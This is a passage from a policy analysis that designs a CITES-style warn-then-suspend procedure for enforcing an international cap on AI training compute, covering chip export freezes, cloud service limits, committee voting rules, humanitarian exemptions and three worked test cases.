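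In the draft agreement, trade restrictions serve mainly to keep chips away from countries outside the coalition. The draft would control exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them. Countries that joined would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant ones might face economic sanctions. For members, inspectors and physical control of the chips matter more than trade restrictions. Under one article, owners must switch off any chip whose activity inspectors cannot verify, and the coalition checks that it stays off. This solves the problem of chips already delivered, which a trade suspension cannot do, but only in countries that let inspectors in.

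An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would be kept small so that it could respond quickly. Both powers could verify compliance by their own means, so neither would have to wait for an international committee's finding. But if the Council needs both votes, it could act against other countries while its two most important members could each block action against themselves. Under CITES, most accused Parties cannot vote on their own cases because few of them hold a regional seat.

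The agreement's summary diagram lists sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, the disruption of superintelligence projects. It gives no order of severity, notice period or condition for lifting a sanction, and the detailed terms are in a full draft text in an appendix. Disrupting another country's data centre is far more severe than a visa ban, and a government facing a visa ban would want to know what would have to happen before its data centres were disrupted.

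### The survey of enforcement mechanisms

Koopmanschap and Barten treat trade controls as a way to stop uncontrolled chips from spreading. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include inspectors at data centres, but only three include export controls on AI chips, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues limits cloud access for countries outside the agreement. The proposals therefore contain more ideas for detecting a breach than for using trade to punish one.

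The paper explicitly leaves out the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violations, along with legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. It therefore does not address who would order a suspension, how much warning a state would get or how it would regain access. It assumes that members refuse to transfer chips to anyone outside the control regime, which suits a country that never joined. This would be a very blunt response to a member that had broken a rule, because expelling it would end inspections of its chips as well as chip transfers, and the agreement needs those inspections to continue.

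Finke comes closest to the question of restoring access, but he asks when the limits should be relaxed for everyone. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and sharing the benefits of AI the two most promising incentives for joining an agreement. They cite research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But the treaty they recommend contains no trade penalty and leaves each member government to pause dangerous projects in its own territory.

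## A warn-then-suspend procedure for AI chips and services

No published proposal appears to combine warnings, a suspension of chip supplies and a way to restore them in one procedure, but two come close. One of them, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a state unless it had been found compliant with an international agency's safeguards. They could reconsider a refusal if the state later came into compliance.

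The full draft text by Scher and colleagues adds deadlines. A member accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as military strikes on AI hardware.

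The procedure below is an original design for the stages between the complaint and the heaviest sanctions. It assumes an agreement that caps the computing power used to train any single AI model. Each member must have a law that binds its companies, report its chips and large training runs every three months, and enforce the cap. The agreement's bodies are modeled on those of CITES: a conference of all members, a committee of fifteen that decides cases, and a secretariat, which here also employs inspectors. Members can leave on four months' notice, as Finke recommends.

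### What a slow procedure gives away

Suppose a state holds 100,000 AI chips and receives 10,000 more every month. The secretariat sends a first letter, and the committee suspends deliveries 18 months later. This delay is realistic, since the first inspection report on Cameroonian timber was due 17 months after the first tips. For simplicity, assume that no chip fails and suppliers fill every order at once. The table shows how many chips the state holds when deliveries stop.

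| Deliveries stop | Orders unchanged | Orders doubled at the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| After 18 months | 280,000 | 460,000 |
| After 3 months | 130,000 | 160,000 |

Doubling orders during the warnings weakens a suspension more than the table suggests. With normal orders and no sanction, the state would have reached 460,000 chips after 36 months. If it doubles its orders during 18 months of warnings, it will still have that many after an 18-month suspension. Doubled orders make up for a suspension as long as the warning period, so with a freeze after three months, they would make up for only three months of suspension. The country-wide CITES suspensions with known dates lasted a median of 22 months, and 18 months of doubled orders would have made up for most of that time.

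Some CITES cases took much longer. Oman was suspended 63 months after its first warning, and in that time the state in the example would have accumulated 730,000 chips without increasing its orders.

Stockpiling would be harder in practice. Chips are often scarce, so suppliers might not fill doubled orders, and the state would have to pay early for hardware that typically lasts only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. But a state that plans to break the agreement can start stockpiling long before it receives a warning letter.

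A quick freeze also does nothing about the first 100,000 chips, so inspectors have to watch them. If each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time, the chips together could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

The design therefore includes a rule that applies before any violation. Every member files a yearly delivery plan, and supplier states license exports only up to the planned number. The secretariat can approve an increase, but not while it has an open case against that member. Under this rule, the state in the example could not double its orders after the first letter, and it would hold 130,000 chips after three months. Scher and colleagues would address stockpiling by letting the Executive Council limit world production of AI chips. A limit for each member is narrower and does not affect everyone else's supply.

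### Seven steps from a letter to restoration

The days in this table run from the date of the first letter.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Measure | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private letter | A missed duty, or credible information about one | Secretariat | Acknowledge in 3 days, answer by day 14 | Request for facts; no increase in deliveries | The answer disproves the complaint, or the member corrects the fault |
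| 2. Help and action plan | The answer does not settle the matter | Secretariat | Plan by day 30 | Legal and technical help; dated tasks; monthly chip counts | Inspectors confirm that the member has completed the tasks |
| 3. Public notice | No adequate plan, or a missed task | Secretariat | Day 45 | Notice to all members; suppliers ship only to sites open to inspectors | Same as step 2 |
| 4. Freeze on new deliveries | The fault remains | Automatic or by committee vote, depending on the failure | Day 90 | Supplier states stop exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them | The law is in force, the reports pass a check, or the chip counts match |
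| 5. Limits on AI services | The fault remains | Same as step 4 | Day 120 | Cloud companies stop renting chips to the state's customers for large training runs | Same as step 4 |
| 6. Full suspension | Proof of forbidden training, hidden chips or refused inspection | Two-thirds of the committee | Day 180 at the earliest | No spare parts, rented chips or business access to finished models, apart from exemptions | Inspectors confirm that the run has stopped and account for the chips |
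| 7. Restoration in stages | The member meets the condition for release | Secretariat, unless a committee majority objects within 14 days | Starts 14 days after the finding | Services return first, then deliveries at half the old rate for six months, then normal trade | No relapse during the six months |

Most of the first three steps come from CITES, including the confidential letter, the offer of help, the action plan and the notice to all members. The accused state can see the evidence and speak at every stage. The CITES Guide encourages Parties to warn the Secretariat when they expect to miss a deadline. In the procedure proposed here, a member that reports its own fault before it receives a letter gets 30 extra days to submit its plan. As under CITES, any member can raise a concern directly with another.

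Unlike CITES, this procedure has a fixed timetable. CITES gives a Party a "reasonable" time and then waits for the next committee meeting, whereas here the secretariat can take the first three steps between meetings. The freeze is set for day 90 so that it takes effect before a state could leave, even if the state gave notice of withdrawal on receiving the letter. If a member gives notice during an open case, the freeze starts at once and continues after the member leaves. Otherwise, leaving would be the easiest response to a warning.

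The list of measures is also complete, so no others can be used. The CITES Guide states that its list is not necessarily exhaustive, which gives the Standing Committee useful flexibility. But under an AI agreement, a government that did not know the worst measure it could face might assume the procedure was a disguised attack on its industry and stop cooperating as soon as the letter arrived.

CITES usually restores a country's trade all at once, although Mali regained its rosewood exports in portions. Under this procedure, a state does not later receive the chips it missed during a freeze, because then the freeze would only have delayed them. If the state in the example were frozen from month 3 to month 12 and then restored in stages, it would hold 160,000 chips at month 18, compared with 280,000 without the freeze.

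Scanlon complained that CITES was moving towards sanctions too quickly, and he would probably object to a freeze after 90 days. Some governments will miss deadlines because they have too few lawyers. The freeze can be defended as mild at first, because it takes no chips away and after one month the state in the example would be missing 10,000 chips out of 140,000.

### Matching the steps to the failure

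| Failure | How the secretariat finds it | Who decides on a freeze | Highest step | What ends the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | It reads the member's laws | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the committee object | 5 | A law in force |
| No reports | The deadline passes | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the committee object | 5 | The missing reports and a surprise count at two sites |
| No enforcement | Chip counts, inspections and information from members | A majority of the committee | 6 | Matching counts and action against those responsible |

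A country that lacks the required law can rarely pass one in 90 days, but a minister can often sign an order in that time. If the government issues an interim order that bans training above the cap and admits inspectors to its data centres, the timetable pauses for twelve months. It can pause only once. Inspectors can test an interim order on its first day, so it is harder to fake than the updates Mongolia sent to avoid a CITES suspension for almost three years. Following the CITES Secretariat's practice, a draft law does not end a freeze that has already begun.

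The first letter goes out the day after a member misses a quarterly reporting deadline, whereas CITES waits until three annual reports are missing. Reports matter more here because they are the main evidence about the chips inside a country. The sanction for missing reports stops at step 5, because cutting off a whole country's access to AI over them would be disproportionate and hard to defend at the World Trade Organization. CITES accepts late reports without checking whether they are true, so this procedure adds the surprise count.

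**Failure to enforce** takes judgement to identify, so the committee has to vote for a freeze instead of merely allowing one. It is also the only one of the three failures that can lead to a full suspension, because a government that tolerates or conducts forbidden training defeats the purpose of the agreement.

If a government fails to comply in several ways, the secretariat runs a separate case for each failure, as CITES does. A country that has passed the required law then gets credit for it even if its reports are still missing.

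### A fast route for acute danger

The CITES committee can skip the letters in exceptional circumstances, but it has no temporary measure for use while it investigates. An AI agreement needs one for cases where 90 days is too long to wait, such as when there is strong evidence that a training run above the cap is under way, that chips are leaving a monitored site, or that a developer has lost control of a model.

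The fast route begins when the secretariat has evidence from at least two sources. One must be a record that its own staff can check, such as a shipping document, a power reading or a cloud company's log. This protects the accused against a rival whose intelligence service is mistaken or lying. Three committee members then have 24 hours to decide by majority. The committee draws the three by lot each quarter, and they cannot include the accused state or a state that supplied the evidence.

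If they agree, supplier states hold deliveries for 14 days and cloud companies pause the suspected run. A paused run can resume from its last saved copy, so a false alarm delays the developer by two weeks but does not erase its work. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice, five days to explain, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once they request access. These deadlines come from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

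The hold lapses unless the committee confirms it by majority vote within the 14 days. If it lapses, suppliers deliver the missing chips at once. In the example above, about 4,600 chips would arrive late. If the committee confirms the hold, steps 4 and 5 apply immediately, and the committee can vote on a full suspension without waiting for day 180. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar safeguard for urgent changes to its rules, which lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them.

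How much the fast route can prevent depends on the cap. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit in that draft, in less than three hours, but would need almost four months to reach 10²⁷. At the lower cap, the run would be over before the three members on duty had met, so only inspectors or monitoring equipment already on site could stop it. The fast route would still prevent the state from adding chips and training a larger model.

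A warn-then-suspend procedure also requires a contact in each government who will respond to warnings. The United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet operational two months later, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

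### Votes when the accused has friends on the committee

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council needs consensus for all its active decisions, so the United States and China could each block action against themselves. They could even block a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.

This design gives five of the fifteen committee seats to the states with the most AI chips or the largest role in making them, and elects the other ten by region, as CITES does. Unlike in CITES, a member can never vote on its own case.

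Excluding the accused state's allies as well would be impractical, because nobody could agree on a list of them and almost every supplier state sells something to the accused or competes with it. Members must instead declare their commercial interests in the case before voting, as the Canadian delegate did over Cambodian monkeys, and the committee must publish its reasons.

The voting rules do more to limit the influence of allies. If the accused holds a seat, the other 14 members vote. An automatic freeze over a missing law or report takes effect unless two-thirds of them object, so the accused needs ten allies to stop it. A freeze over weak enforcement needs eight votes in favour, so seven allies can block it. A full suspension needs ten votes, so five allies can block it. Six governments spoke up for India when the CITES committee discussed the Vantara zoo. Under the rules proposed here,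 six votes would have stopped a full suspension but neither kind of freeze.

Decisions at the World Trade Organization are even harder to vote down. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless a party appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Such rules shift power to the officials who establish the facts. A secretariat that dislikes a government could call its law inadequate and leave it needing support from ten others. Under the AI procedure, an accused government can therefore ask three independent lawyers to decide within ten days whether its law or report meets the published requirements, a review that CITES does not offer.

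### Advice or duty

The CITES committee only advises Parties to stop trading, and some ignore the advice. This works tolerably for wildlife because an importer that ignores the advice buys only part of what is for sale. But a single chip-supplying country that ignored similar advice could provide everything a suspended state needs, and its companies would have a strong financial motive to do so.

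Governments would join more readily if suspensions were advisory, and a supplier state that disagreed with one decision could ignore it without leaving the agreement. If a few large members felt trapped by a duty to suspend trade, they might withdraw and cause the whole system to collapse.

Under this design, supplier states must carry out freezes, limits on services and full suspensions. The same decisions are advisory for other members, which have little to withhold. Each supplier state writes the secretariat's list of frozen countries into its own export rules before the agreement takes effect, so that adding a country to the list changes the licensing decision without a new political debate. This follows the strong form of enforcement that Harack describes.

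The United States already does something similar on its own by restricting exports through its licensing system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that export restrictions are currently the most operational way to enforce rules through AI hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared version, in which members keep a common list of restricted countries and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. It warns that such controls appear difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break them.

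That warning applies here too. A president who can write the list into export rules can usually remove it. If a supplier state ships chips to a frozen country, the other members can only open a case against the supplier, and they would need other suppliers to carry out the sanction. The duty mainly makes disobedience visible and forces a government to change its own rules before it ships.

### Medical, safety and civilian uses

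A suspension that shut down hospital software would harm patients who had no part in the breach, and would probably lose the support of the members who must vote for it. But the label "medical" is as easy to abuse as "cultural exchange" in the Lao wildlife decree, and a developer could register its data centre as a clinic.

The design therefore exempts services but not chips. A chip delivered to a hospital can train a model as well as any other chip, and nobody can get it back. If the hospital uses a finished model in a supplier's data centre, the supplier can see how much the hospital uses it and for what. Hospitals, emergency services, and power and water companies keep this access at every step, up to their average use over the previous six months. They can also replace a failed chip if they return it.

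Safety exemptions have no limit. A suspended state continues to receive security updates, model-testing tools, incident warnings and equipment for inspectors, because it may still be running dangerous systems, and cutting off its safety tools would increase the danger to everyone.

Other civilian users lose nothing before step 6, since the step 5 limits on services affect only large training runs. In a full suspension, businesses and government offices outside the protected group lose access to foreign models after 60 days, which gives them time to move their data. Individuals can keep using ordinary chatbots. Some firms would no doubt keep using the models through employees' personal accounts.

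These exemptions weaken the sanction because the bystanders they protect have less reason to complain to the government. The pressure on Mexico came from exporters who had no part in the breach. But banks and software companies would still complain, and they usually have better access to ministers than patients do.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a different kind of exemption. Its technical body can allow training runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes the exemption. A state under suspension should not receive these exemptions, because its inspectors and reports are in doubt.

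### First test: a small state without laws

Suppose a small state hosts one data centre with 3,000 chips, owned by a foreign company. The state has no law on AI training, and nobody in its government works on the subject full time.

The secretariat sends a letter and a model law. Legal help need not be slow, since the CITES Secretariat analysed Oman's draft law in six days. If the justice minister signs an interim order by day 60, the timetable pauses for a year and the inspectors visit. A year is a realistic amount of time for parliament to pass the law, since Oman adopted its own nine months after its suspension began. If the minister does nothing, the freeze starts on day 90. The company then cannot expand its data centre, which gives it a good reason to press the minister to act.

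The procedure should work fairly well here, though it may produce a law that the state cannot enforce. The state could copy the model law exactly and still have no official who can tell a training run from ordinary use. The secretariat's inspectors would then have to do the national regulator's work, possibly for years. CITES has the same problem with countries whose laws are in Category 1.

The secretariat also has to choose its cases. At the end of 2024, 67 CITES Parties had incomplete laws, and that many cases would overwhelm a new organisation. The secretariat therefore opens a case over a missing law only if the country has a data centre with at least 1,000 chips, the size at which Trager and colleagues suggest licensing. A freeze would also have little effect on a country with no large data centres. A developer could try to avoid this threshold by building several sites of 900 chips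 in different countries, so the secretariat adds together all sites that one owner controls or that work on the same task.

Most of these early cases would probably involve poor countries, as in the CITES suspensions that Voigt and Scanlon counted. Free legal help and the interim order would make that less unfair but would not remove the imbalance.

### Second test: a transit state with weak customs

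The next state imports 10,000 chips a month under licences that name the data centres meant to receive them. Inspectors find only 6,000 of each month's chips at those addresses. The rest have been resold, and nobody in the customs service knows where they went.

At that rate, 12,000 chips would disappear in three months, more than twice the roughly 5,000 in the American smuggling case of December 2025. Over the 18 months of the slow procedure, 72,000 would disappear.

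The secretariat can compare the suppliers' records with the chips on site, so it has better evidence than in most CITES enforcement cases. From day 45, suppliers ship only to sites that admit inspectors. If the committee votes for a freeze on day 90, a data centre can still receive a new batch once inspectors have found its previous batch in place, much as Mali could export rosewood whose legal origin it had proved. This lets honest companies keep receiving their 6,000 chips a month while cutting off the smugglers' customers. The state earns money from its data centres and wants to keep its suppliers, so it has good reasons to cooperate.

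Smugglers will probably move to other countries after a freeze, as rosewood traders may have done after Nigeria's suspension. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, pledged to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which also became important importers of AI chips, did not join the pledge. The secretariat would therefore check every country whose chip imports rise by more than 50% in the three months after a freeze elsewhere.

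It would also struggle to make the first count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked just for large sites. In the first year, inspectors could easily mistake bad bookkeeping for smuggling, so the committee should be slow to vote for a freeze based on a single count.

The freeze also punishes the wrong government if the chips ended up in another member state. The secretariat then has to open a second case in the state where the chips reappear, which may be much more powerful. Meanwhile, the 12,000 chips already lost would remain in use.

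Chips that need a renewable licence would help to solve this problem, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include such licences among the tools for a global pause on large training runs, along with a worldwide chip register and identity checks on buyers. They acknowledge that some of these tools, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use. The design leaves licences out for now, since many governments would refuse chips that a foreign authority could switch off.

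### Third test: a supplier state that refuses inspection

Suppose the secretariat has good evidence of a forbidden training run in an American data centre, and the United States refuses to admit inspectors. The three members on duty order a 14-day hold. The company doing the training owns its chips, so no cloud provider can pause the run, and the hold can only stop new deliveries.

AI chips come largely from Taiwan, with memory from South Korea, and both places depend on American military protection. South Korea has also signed the November declaration, which calls for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and supply chain disruptions. Halting memory shipments to the United States would look like economic coercion as well as a supply chain disruption.

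Taiwan might not be a member. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI. But Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States. An AI agreement modeled on this one would give a central role to the government that the committee was trying to sanction.

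The committee could still vote for a full suspension, and members could refuse American AI services. But five friendly members could block the vote, and the United States has more than five. Even if the vote passed, American companies would keep their large home market. The political climate makes compliance even less likely. At the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

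China would be nearly as hard to pressure. In the same month, Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own industry, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He has an interest in claiming that American export policy doesn't hurt American sales, but if he is right, a freeze would withhold chips that China hardly buys. A freeze on chipmaking equipment would hurt China more, though American-led controls already restrict much of that equipment.

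The steps after the public notice therefore fail against both powers. The remaining legal response is for other members to stop observing the agreement themselves, which the general law of treaties allows when one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others. This would be a strange remedy, because it would respond to one forbidden training run by permitting several more. The threat may still deter a government that prefers a mutual limit to an open race, but it does not require a committee or timetable.

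For the United States and China, inspectors would have to be inside the data centres before any dispute began. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires this for monitored training runs, which cannot start until both American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved them in writing. If either government expelled the other's inspectors, the other would know the same day.
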